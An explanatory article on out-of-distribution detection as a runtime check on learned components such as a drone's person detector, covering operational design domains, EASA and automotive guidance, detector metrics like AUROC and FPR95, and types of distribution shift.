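# Out-of-distribution detection as a runtime check on a learned component's operating domain

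## What an operating domain is, and what a novelty detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for detecting inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning system learned from. Safety engineers use it to check a learned component, such as a neural network that finds people in aerial photographs, during operation. Developers test the component under certain conditions before it goes into service, and the detector flags inputs that seem to fall outside those conditions. The detector is one kind of runtime monitor, a part that checks a component's inputs, internal states or outputs while the system runs and can reject them.

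Learned components need such a check because of how developers build them. A programmer writes a landing-gear controller from a specification, and a reviewer can go through the code case by case. Nobody can specify which patterns of pixels show a person, so developers train a function on labelled examples and test it on examples they held back. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that this test assumes the training data, the test data and the data met in use all come from the same distribution.

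The error rate on a large test set is a good estimate of the error rate in service while the assumption holds, but it can be far off once the assumption fails. Suppose a person detector is wrong on 1% of its test images, and 5% of the images in service come from conditions that nobody tested. If the error rate on those images is *e*, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × *e*, which could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. More testing under the old conditions would not narrow that range, because it gives no information about *e*. The developers can either collect evidence about the new conditions or find a way to detect them in service and stop relying on the component when they arise.

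### The stated domain

Detecting that a component has left its operating domain requires a statement of that domain. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which a component should work, as parameters with limits. The term comes from driving automation, and its common definition is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that dates from 2014 and is usually called J3016. The definition covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, along with road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

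A single bad reading does not always mean the system has left its domain. In another of SAE's examples, a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines comes to a short stretch where they have faded. It continues by using a digital map or following the car ahead. If the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over. Under the 2023 ISO standard *Road Vehicles*, the ODD of a fully automated, "level 5" vehicle is unlimited, so a domain monitor has nothing to check.

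The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted SAE's definition for machine learning in its 2024 concept paper and made it more demanding. EASA's ODD gives each operating parameter both a range and a distribution, which describes how often each value in the range should occur. Two drone operators might both keep between 20 and 50 metres, one nearly always close to 25 and the other close to 48. Their ranges are the same, but a component trained on the first operator's photographs would have few training examples from the height where the second one works. EASA's definition also allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. For example, an aircraft's flight envelope is the set of allowed combinations of altitude and airspeed, and a speed that is safe at one altitude may be forbidden at another.

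EASA distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component from the operational domain (OD) of the whole system. Aviation engineers have long recorded the conditions in which an aircraft must work, but not formally enough for machine learning or in enough detail for choosing training data. The ODD refines that record for the learned component.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use an invented example to show how an operating domain narrows from the aircraft to a component to the model inside it. The flight envelope applies to the whole aircraft. A component that works only during take-off needs just the low-speed, low-altitude part of that envelope, with speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The developers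 then find too few recordings of take-offs from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and up, and other software in the component has to handle the altitudes below zero. The example also contains a mistake of a kind found in real specifications, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Unless the designers meant to exclude those aircraft, they discover the omission only in service.

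### Two lists of limits for one drone

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a six-rotor drone as a stand-in for an air taxi. A neural network on board looked for people on the landing site so that the landing could be stopped if anyone was there. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) defines separate domains for the aircraft and the network, each with its own list of limits.

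| Parameter | Aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) | Why it matters to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People cover fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight blurs the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Tilt changes how a person looks from above |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones at the airfield | The background stays plain, without trees or streets |
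| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit | |

At 70 metres on a clear day, the drone is well within the first list and outside the second. It may keep flying, but nobody should rely on the network's output about the landing site. A component's limits are usually tighter than the system's, as they are here. EASA allows a component's range to be wider than the system's in some cases, because training on a wider range can improve performance within the narrower one.

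The DLR team set these limits from its training data and engineering judgement. The camera-angle limit, for instance, began as an estimate of how far the drone would tilt as it sped up and slowed down. That is a reasonable way to start, but a domain stated this way still has to be validated. The validated domain is the part of the possible inputs and conditions for which test evidence shows that the component performs as required. A team can widen its stated domain by editing a table, without the flights and labelled images needed to validate the wider one. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA uses "assurance" to mean evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within the domain its makers have declared.

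### Checking a measurement and checking the input

DLR's drone carries two sorts of monitor, and the difference between them runs through the whole subject.

The altitude monitor applies a rule that the drone is outside the network's domain if its height above the ground is below 20 metres or above 50. To calculate this height, the software takes the drone's height above an idealised model of the Earth's surface from satellite positioning and subtracts the terrain elevation, which it looks up on a map. The monitor does not use the camera. Similar rules cover speed, camera angle and position.

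The second monitor is a novelty detector, also called an OOD detector, and it examines the photograph itself. It computes a few properties of each frame, such as overall brightness and the share of the image made up of edges, and compares them with the values from the training photographs. A frame whose values were rare or absent in training counts as out-of-distribution. In general, an input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the reference data, usually the training set, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

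The second check, the novelty detector, differs from the first mainly because it takes its limits from data. Those limits would change if the team retrained the network on other photographs. The fact that it looks at an image matters less, since fixed rules can do that too. For example, DLR's engineers also considered cut-offs on brightness and edges, chosen in advance to reject very dark or badly blurred frames.

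Each check can miss problems that the other catches. If a film of dirt settles on the lens while the drone hovers at 30 metres, the flight still satisfies every rule in the table, and only a check of the image can reveal the problem. A photograph of bare concrete from 60 metres may have ordinary brightness and edges, but the people in it would be smaller than any in the training set. The altitude rule rejects that frame. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify rules and regulators can certify them. However, rules cover only the parameters someone thought to list.

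EASA calls an input an "outlier" if it lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. It calls an input a "novelty" if it lies within every listed range but would have fallen outside if the list had included a missing parameter. The dirty lens is an example, if the list sets no limit for image clarity. Machine-learning researchers use "novelty" more loosely for any unfamiliar input, and a novelty detector scores both outliers and novelties in EASA's sense. Safety engineers want the detector mostly for the omitted parameters, since a rule can check the listed ones.

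### Three sets that do not coincide

"Within the stated domain", "similar to the training data" and "handled correctly" are different conditions, and Dario and colleagues use a diagram to distinguish them. Of all the images a camera could deliver, only some comply with the ODD, and only some of those belong to the training distribution. The model scope is the set of inputs on which this particular model is correct. It includes most but not all of the training distribution, as well as some images that comply with the ODD but fall outside the training distribution.

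Hodge and colleagues use a similar picture and illustrate it with a traffic-sign reader built for European cars. Their example, slightly extended, fills in the regions:

| Sign in front of the car | In stated domain? | In training distribution? | In model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common European sign, read correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European sign with enough training images that the model still failed to learn | Yes | Yes | No |
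| European sign almost absent from the training images, read correctly anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same rare sign, misread | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese sign | No | No | Usually not |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the last three rows. In the third row, the flag discards a correct answer, and in the second, the detector does not flag an input that the model gets wrong. Neither is a fault in the detector, because it measures how familiar an input is, which only roughly indicates whether the model's answer is correct. No monitor can look up the model scope instead, because that would require the right answer to every input, and a system that had those answers would not need the model.

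The nesting of the first two circles is also a choice. Dario and colleagues put the training distribution inside the stated domain because developers are supposed to collect data that represents that domain, but they acknowledge that, in theory, the two need not match. In their own experiment, they took a public set of 12,212 synthetic images for training runway detectors and compared the aircraft's position and attitude in each with the landing approach they had specified. Only 7,868 images, about 64%, lay inside it, and the team removed the other 4,344 before training. A novelty detector built on the full set would have accepted similar images as familiar, although the specification excludes them.

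Where the validated domain falls in this picture depends on the test data. Developers commonly draw their test images from the same source as their training images. When they do, the tests mostly cover the small circle and leave the ring around it largely untested, regardless of the specification.

### A score and a threshold

Images become gradually less typical of the training set, so someone has to decide where "familiar" stops. A detector therefore has two parts, a scoring function and a threshold. The scoring function gives each input a single number, the novelty score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. The monitor accepts inputs that score at or below the threshold and flags those above it.

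The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an in-distribution input that the monitor flags. A missed novelty is an out-of-distribution input that it accepts. Take ten photographs with invented scores, six from the training conditions ("in") and four from elsewhere ("out"):

| Score | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
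| Origin | in | in | in | in | out | in | out | in | out | out |

With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor flags four photographs. One of these, with a score of 0.70, is a false alarm, so the monitor wrongly flags one of the six in-distribution photographs (17%). It also misses one of the four unfamiliar photographs (25%), which scores 0.35. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 catches all four unfamiliar photographs but increases the false alarms to two. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms but misses two unfamiliar photographs. No threshold avoids both errors because the two groups' scores overlap.

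Researchers who compare detectors usually want a figure that does not depend on one choice of threshold. The most common is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of novelties caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves, and the area under it has a simple meaning: the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The ten photographs form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The unfamiliar photograph at 0.35 outscores four of the familiar ones, the one at 0.60 outscores five, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 outscore all six. That makes 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs in the right order, and an AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875. (A tie would count as half.)

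The other common figure, FPR95, is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. The abbreviation means "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which confuses newcomers because the "positives" are the familiar inputs. FPR95 is the rate of missed novelties at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so lower is better. With only six familiar photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.70. Two of the four unfamiliar photographs score below that, so FPR95 is 50%.

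So the same detector has a respectable AUROC but misses half the unfamiliar photographs at the threshold FPR95 uses. The main cause is the familiar photograph that scored 0.70. If it had scored 0.45, AUROC would rise only from 0.875 to 0.917, while FPR95 would halve to 25%. AUROC averages over all pairs, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the few most unusual familiar inputs, which a monitor must tolerate to avoid constant false alarms.

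Both figures also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the evaluator picked. If the evaluator replaced the photographs that scored 0.35 and 0.60 with two taken with the lens cap on, AUROC might well reach 1 without any change to the detector. Neither calculation uses the network's answers. The labels record where each photograph came from, so even an AUROC of 1 would not show how many people the network had failed to find.

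## What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

EASA set out what it expects of learned components in the second issue of its concept paper, the 2024 source of the aviation definitions above. EASA wrote the paper as guidance, not yet law, so that "applicants", companies seeking approval for a product, know what to prepare for before formal rules exist. It covers systems that assist a human (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2). EASA states its expectations as numbered objectives, often with an "anticipated means of compliance", an early suggestion of how an applicant might meet them.

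### From the specification to the warning

Under EASA's objective DA-02, the requirements set for a learned component at the start of development must include monitoring of its ODD and detection of out-of-distribution input data. EASA lists these separately, and they correspond to the two kinds of monitor on DLR's drone. Under DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them, where possible, to parameters of the whole system's domain. Some ODD parameters, such as the contrast of a camera image or the blur from vibration, will have no counterpart in the system's domain.

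Later objectives turn these requirements into equipment and procedures. The table applies them to DLR's landing-site drone. The last column is illustrative and does not describe DLR's design.

| Step | Objective | What the applicant provides | On the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | DA-02 | Requirements for ODD monitoring, OOD detection and recording | "Flag frames from above 50 m, and frames unlike the training photographs" |
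| Define the domain | DA-03 | ODD parameters, traced to the system's domain | 20 to 50 m, within the aircraft's 0 to 100 m |
| Monitor inputs | EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the ODD in range and distribution | Compare altitude and image properties with the declared values |
| Monitor outputs | EXP-06, EXP-07 | Checks that performance and confidence stay within set limits | Flag detections with low confidence |
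| Record | EXP-08, EXP-09 | A log of the monitors' results, with inputs and outputs | Store each flag with its frame |
| Warn | EXP-18, EXP-19 | User procedures and timely information about unsafe conditions | Tell the remote pilot that the landing-site check is unreliable |
| Mitigate | SRM-01, SRM-02 | A decision on whether the remaining risk needs another layer of protection, and that layer | Abandon the landing or switch to a conventional backup |

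Output monitors may not reliably catch unfamiliar inputs that the input monitor misses, although an odd photograph might produce a low confidence. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, points out that if a network learns in training to estimate its own uncertainty, the estimate only makes sense for in-distribution inputs. A monitor that relies on such an estimate under EXP-07 therefore depends on the input monitor working first. Under EXP-06, the system can only monitor a substitute for accuracy, because nobody has the correct answers during a flight, and the objective does not name a substitute.

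The log has to let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Operators would use it to manage day-to-day safety, and the manufacturer would use it to look for gradual changes in the inputs. For airborne systems, accident investigators also need the data after a crash, so EASA asks for memory that survives the impact.

All of this depends on a well-chosen list of parameters. EASA wants subject-matter experts to review the list for correctness and completeness. This review is the main defence against omitted parameters, which produce what EASA calls "novelties". EASA gives less help with drawing up the list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from DLR, criticises the framework for giving only limited guidance on getting from assumptions about the whole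 system to the ODD of a component and the neural networks inside it.

### Range and distribution

EXP-05 requires the input monitor to cover the ODD "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The distribution part makes this harder to meet, because a monitor can check the range of a single input but needs many inputs to tell whether the distribution has changed.

For simple parameters such as altitude and speed, Cima and colleagues suggest classical goodness-of-fit tests, which measure how well a sample matches an expected distribution. Suppose the drone's ODD specifies that 10% of photographs come from between 40 and 50 metres, and the drone hovers at 45 metres for a minute, taking ten photographs a second. At least 600 of its last 1,000 photographs come from that band, compared with about 100 expected under the ODD. A standard test would raise the alarm because it assumes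 the photographs are independent, and chance would practically never produce such a gap among independent photographs. The alarm would be false, because the photographs are near-copies of one another and hovering at 45 metres is allowed.

Comparing whole flights instead of single photographs would remove this false alarm, but the monitor would need many flights to detect a change, which is far too slow to warn the pilot. The objective does not specify the period over which the monitor should judge the distribution. EASA's safety-assessment objectives suggest a way to divide the monitoring between fast and slow checks. Under SA-02, the applicant records data to confirm that the assumptions about the ODD still hold, and under SA-03 it defines the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for doing so. Fast checks on single inputs can then trigger warnings, and slower checks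 on the records can reveal that operators use the component differently than its developers expected.

### Outside the domain

EASA assumes that some inputs will come from outside the domain, for example because a sensor fails or the conditions of use change. It lists three measures in its means of compliance and expects applicants to need some combination of them: detecting such inputs, maintaining the intended behaviour when they fall outside the component's ODD, and keeping the operation safe when they fall outside the whole system's domain.

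At 70 metres, DLR's drone is outside only the network's limits, so something else, perhaps a remote pilot looking at the landing site, would have to do the network's job. At 110 metres, the drone is outside both domains. EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its intended function there, but asks for monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

EASA thinks monitoring the boundaries of the operating domain could be relatively simple when the inputs are a handful of sensor readings. It expects monitoring to be much harder for images, video and natural language, and says only that techniques such as an "out of distribution discriminator" could be considered. So an applicant must write OOD detection into the requirements without knowing which technique EASA would accept.

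Under SRM-01, the applicant looks at what training, testing and explaining the model have left unproven, and decides whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. This is more likely if the function is critical or the level of automation is high. EASA's examples are an off switch for the user and a monitor on the component's output that disables the component and hands over to a traditional backup. The layer cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, and it may have to be independent of the learned component. Independence would be hard to achieve with a novelty detector that reads the network's internal values, because one fault could affect both the detector and the network.

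### The detector in the safety assessment

Cima and colleagues treat OOD detection as essential to the safety case because test results apply in service only while the data distribution stays the same. Developers can examine the test data at leisure, but they need a detector to check the data that arrives in service.

According to the same report, a detector performs a statistical test, which gives evidence for or against a hypothesis but never a definite yes or no. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and many statistical methods fail with so many dimensions. Engineers therefore reduce the image to a few figures, such as brightness and contrast, or to the output of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. If those figures have the wrong distribution across a set of images, so do the images. However, the figures can have the right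 distribution when the images do not, because a strange object can appear in a photograph with ordinary brightness and contrast.

Image correction can also hide a problem. Software can brighten a dark photograph until its average brightness is normal, but the result may still contain less information than a photograph taken in good light. A monitor that measures brightness only after correction would miss this.

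The report's main example is a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Cima and colleagues rate wrong guidance from this system as a "minor" failure if the crew get a warning about it. Without a warning, they rate it "major", or "hazardous" if another aircraft really is a threat. A detector that catches an unfamiliar image in time can therefore turn a hazardous failure into a minor one. A false alarm would amount to losing the function with a warning, which is also minor.

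These ratings assume that the crew also watches for traffic. In the version for an autonomous aircraft, losing the traffic alerts while another aircraft is a threat counts as hazardous even if the system reports the loss, so a false alarm that shuts down traffic detection at that moment would be dangerous.

Cima and colleagues reject the general use of a less trusted network with a highly trusted monitor that can take control from it, an arrangement some engineers would accept. Recognising an unsafe situation may take a system as complex as the network, and even a perfect monitor would only reveal failures, so the network could still fail often at its job. They propose a high assurance level for the network, the tracking software and the OOD monitor together, which applicants could not lower by adding an outer safety monitor. They contrast this with an automated taxiing system whose designers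 included an OOD detector but did not trust it to enforce safety.

This seems the sounder position where there is no simple fallback, as with traffic detection. It is less convincing for a drone that can abort its landing and climb. The public version of the report omits, for confidentiality, the section meant to show the proposed assurance levels in a complete system.

### No figure to meet

None of the objectives above specifies a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate or a test for the detector. The applicant has to derive the figures from the safety assessment. Where that assessment has to be quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often the component fails. Cima and colleagues ask for a careful analysis of the probability that the detector misses out-of-distribution data.

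For large aeroplanes, regulators generally want a hazardous failure to occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. Suppose, for illustration, that unfamiliar images cause wrong guidance during a real collision threat once in 100,000 flight hours. The detector may then miss at most one in 100 of those cases. If they occur once in 10,000 hours, it may miss at most one in 1,000.

The applicant needs about 300 independent cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one case in 100. A detector that misses 1% of cases would catch all of 299 cases with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Collecting 300 strange images is easier than making them representative of those the detector will meet in service, because the detector exists to handle images nobody could list in advance. Cima and colleagues refer to the first EASA–Daedalean report (2020),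 which gives a framework for verifying learned detectors regardless of the technique they use.

To limit the possible harm, EASA will initially accept learned components in aircraft only at software assurance level C or below. The level reflects how bad a failure would be, with A for the worst. On a large aeroplane, software whose failure would be hazardous normally needs level B, so a traffic-warning system with the ratings above might not qualify.

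### Pending rules and standards

These objectives date from 2024, and EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. EASA presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, with a second proposal planned for 2026.

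EASA will not keep all the objectives in their present form. In slides inviting comments on the proposal, it marked the objective on environmental impact "keep as is" but moved the question of over-reliance on AI to its work on human factors. The wording of EXP-05 may therefore change before the final rules. However, EASA still includes performance monitoring in the evidence it asks for in its 2026 discussion paper.

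In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", or Level 3, where the human user may be far away or absent. Under EXP-19, the monitor's warning goes to a user, so if nobody is there to receive it, the mitigation has to start automatically.

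Industry is developing its own process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented Draft 7 in August 2025, during ballots at SAE and open consultation at EUROCAE. The first issue is to cover only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, that stop learning before they enter service. MAA (2025), the regulator of British military aviation, similarly recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed within a defined ODD.

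The draft standard and EASA's concept paper both set the limit for aircraft at level C. They differ for air traffic management, where software has its own scale and level 1 is the most critical. The draft covers software up to level 2, which EASA's paper excludes for now. Level 2 software that fully meets the draft standard could therefore still fall outside what EASA said it would initially accept.

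### Road vehicles

Among automotive standards, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still unsafe, such as a camera system that cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. A network that misreads an unfamiliar image usually falls under ISO 21448, since every part of it is working.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both approaches to learned components in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, then assemble evidence that the system meets them. The document also includes a clause on measures during operation. The target for an OOD detector would therefore depend on the vehicle and on what the detector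 has to prevent, much as in aviation.

SAE's J3016, the source of the common definition of an ODD, classifies driving automation and imposes no requirements, but its description of Level 3 implies a difficult task for the monitor. A Level 3 system drives by itself within its ODD while a human stays ready to take over. It has to determine whether it is *about to* exceed the limits of the ODD and ask the human to intervene in good time. A detector that examines one image at a time flags a change only once it is visible. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres before they do. The detector might flag gradually thickening fog that early but would not flag a sudden snow squall in time, so the system would also need maps, weather reports or other information about the road ahead.

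### Language models

The aviation texts barely cover language models. In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA classifies generative AI based on large language models as "hybrid AI", its category for combinations of techniques. EASA's long-term plan for AI includes hybrid AI, but the objectives in the second issue apply only to machine learning, including deep learning, and EASA leaves the rest of the plan's scope to later issues. Its announcement of the third issue says that the proposal completes that scope, but does not name language models.

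EASA's 2024 paper lists natural language processing, along with images and video, as a field where monitoring the limits of a domain could be much more complicated. EASA also asks for training data for language applications to reflect differences among users, such as their accents. One of the paper's examples of a Level 2 system is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot to divide up their tasks.

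Several details of the guidance would be hard to apply to a language model. EASA expects that an ODD may be harder to characterise when the training data has no labels, as with most of the text that language models learn from. Under EASA's definition, data from a different time than the training data is also likely to count as out-of-distribution. Taken literally, that could cover much of what people type into a language model after its training ends, including many questions it answers correctly. The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 is limited to supervised learning, so it would exclude models that developers have refined through reinforcement learning.

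The objectives on off-the-shelf models would also cause difficulty. An applicant has to confirm that the model suits the task, analyse the functions the applicant will not use and prepare to deactivate them. This is manageable for a vision network that recognises twenty kinds of object when the aircraft needs three. But an airline that bought a general-purpose language model to summarise maintenance records would have to deal with its ability to translate, write software and give medical advice, and these abilities cannot be switched off separately. The airline could try to block requests for them with an input monitor, but the monitor would have to recognise every kind of request that does not concern maintenance records.

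## Covariate shift, semantic shift and the changes an input monitor cannot see

EASA asks applicants to detect inputs from outside the domain, but conditions can change in several ways, and an input monitor can only detect some of them. Let *x* be an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and *y* its correct answer. The joint distribution gives the probability of each pair of input and answer, and it splits into two factors:

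*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

The factor *p*(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. In semantic shift, the correct answers lie outside the set of labels the component learned, so *p*(*y*) was zero for them in training. In concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so an input seen in training has a new correct answer.

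Suppose a classifier takes a photograph of a British road sign and outputs the rule a car must follow. Fog makes the photographs greyer, but a 30 mph sign still means 30 mph. In France, the car passes a sign with a crossed-out horn, which forbids honking. That rule is not among the classifier's possible outputs, so any output would be wrong. In Britain, a white disc with a black diagonal bar means that the national speed limit applies, which is 60 mph for cars on a single-carriageway road. If Parliament lowered that limit to 50 mph, the signs would look the same and the classifier would still output 60.

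| Event | Shift | *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y* \| *x*) | Can the classifier output the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Covariate | Changes | Unchanged | Yes |
| French sign | Semantic | Changes | All on a label the classifier lacks | No |
| New speed law | Concept | Unchanged | Moves from 60 to 50 | Yes, but it has learned the old one |

The terms vary between authors. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses both "concept shift" and "semantic shift" for a change in *p*(*y* | *x*). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift as a change in *p*(*y* | *x*) while *p*(*x*) stays the same, which would fit the new law better than the French sign. Researchers who study data streams use the term "drift", and *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives their usual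 terms, "virtual drift" for a change in *p*(*x*) and "real drift" for a change in *p*(*y* | *x*). For monitoring, the French sign and the new law should be kept separate, because a monitor has a chance of detecting only the sign.

### Why no input monitor detects the new law

A monitor computes its novelty score *s*(*x*) from the photograph or from the classifier's internal values and output, which themselves depend only on the photograph. The share of inputs that the monitor flags is therefore the probability that *s*(*x*) exceeds the threshold when *x* comes from *p*(*x*). The new law does not change *p*(*x*), so it cannot change this share. If the monitor flagged 5% of photographs before the law, it will flag 5% afterwards, and they will be the same kinds of photograph. Pooling a million photographs would not reveal the change either, because their distribution is also the same.

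Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran four such monitors on 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club. When Solozobov altered the loans' outcomes but not the borrowers' data, no reading changed at all in any period. The monitors do not use outcomes, so this result was certain and is mainly a check on the software. When the borrowers' data shifted, an index of the change rose by up to 1.84, where a common industry threshold for raising an alarm is 0.2.

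The inputs and the correct answers often change together, and according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that work without labels rely on this. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls the combination "mixture drift" and concludes that such detectors can find only mixture drift and virtual drift. If the government put up redesigned signs along with the new law, a monitor might flag the new design but would still accept the old discs.

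Feedback about correct answers would reveal the new law, but it can be slow. In consumer credit, Solozobov puts the delay at 12 to 36 months. The other remedy is to use information from outside the photograph. If the system knows the date, a simple rule can reject the classifier's answers once too much time has passed since the developers last checked the law.

### Whether to flag the fog

Fog and the French sign both change *p*(*x*), so a monitor can in principle detect either. Researchers agree that it should flag the French sign but disagree about the fog.

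*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) argues that a detector should flag new classes but accept known classes in a new style, which it calls full-spectrum detection. This is mainly because machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, and a detector that flags every change of style works against that aim. In one of the paper's benchmarks, a classifier learns to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the Valencia region, and the detector is expected to accept X-rays from a hospital in Hannover. If it flagged every image from a different machine, the classifier would be useful only at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

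Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of benchmarks, add that a person sorting photographs of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. They also point out that systems usually withhold an answer when the detector flags an input, so flagging a change of style wastes any ability the classifier has to handle it. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) still take this view in *ClusterMine*, where they describe the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift.

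Engineers who monitor an operating domain start from the evidence supporting the component. Dario and colleagues list covariate and semantic shifts together as threats that a monitor should reject, because gaps in the training data may have left the model fragile to both. Some machine-learning researchers also want to detect changes of style for their own sake. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines covariate shift without reference to labels, as a change in an image's fine detail while its coarse structure keeps the same distribution.

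Fog doesn't change the correct label for an image, but the network may no longer predict it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a standard image classifier correctly labelled 76% of ordinary test images, but only 54% when the test set also included corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images of the same classes. A full-spectrum detector should accept all of these images, including the many that the classifier gets wrong.

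The test record is a better guide than human perception to which inputs a safety monitor should accept. If the developers tested the sign classifier in fog down to 200 metres of visibility and it performed as required, the monitor should accept such fog. It should flag fog if they never tested the classifier in it, even when a person could read the sign easily. The same applies to the X-rays from Hannover. Full-spectrum benchmarks cannot make this distinction, because they treat every change of style as acceptable and don't record which conditions developers have validated.

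### The same detectors under both aims

The choice of aim greatly affects how well a detector appears to work. The table compares four scores on tests with digits (Yang, Zhou and Liu) and photographs (Zhang and colleagues). The standard test leaves out restyled images, while the full-spectrum test includes them as familiar inputs.

| Score | Familiar | Unfamiliar | AUROC, standard | AUROC, full-spectrum |
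|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Handwritten digits | Letters | 0.997 | 0.255 |
| Energy | Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.999 | 0.376 |
| SEM | Handwritten digits | Letters | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| SEM | Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.950 | 0.802 |
| Top-class confidence | Photographs in 1,000 classes | Similar new classes | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| MOS | Photographs in 1,000 classes | Similar new classes | 0.729 | 0.662 |

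The energy score combines the network's raw outputs for all classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu designed the SEM score for the full-spectrum aim, and it subtracts an estimate of how unusual the image's style is. For clothing, energy is better than SEM on the standard test and far worse on the full-spectrum test. The ranking of top-class confidence and MOS, a method that sorts the classes into groups, also reverses between the two tests. A buyer who looked only at the standard results could choose the wrong detector for a system that has to tolerate changes of style.

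The AUROC of 0.255 is well below chance, mostly because of which images the test counts as familiar. These are 10,000 digits in the training style and 35,330 in other styles, mostly photographs of house numbers. If the energy score ranked every letter above the training-style digits but below all the restyled ones, each letter would outscore 10,000 of the 45,330 familiar images, giving an AUROC of 0.22. The measured value is close to this, so the detector probably gave most restyled digits higher novelty scores than the letters. A developer who had validated the classifier only on plain handwritten digits would want the house numbers flagged and would count this result as a success.

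Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried a score based only on style, measured in the network's first layer. It reached 0.998 for the letters on the standard test, so a detector can do almost perfectly on that test without any information about what an image shows.

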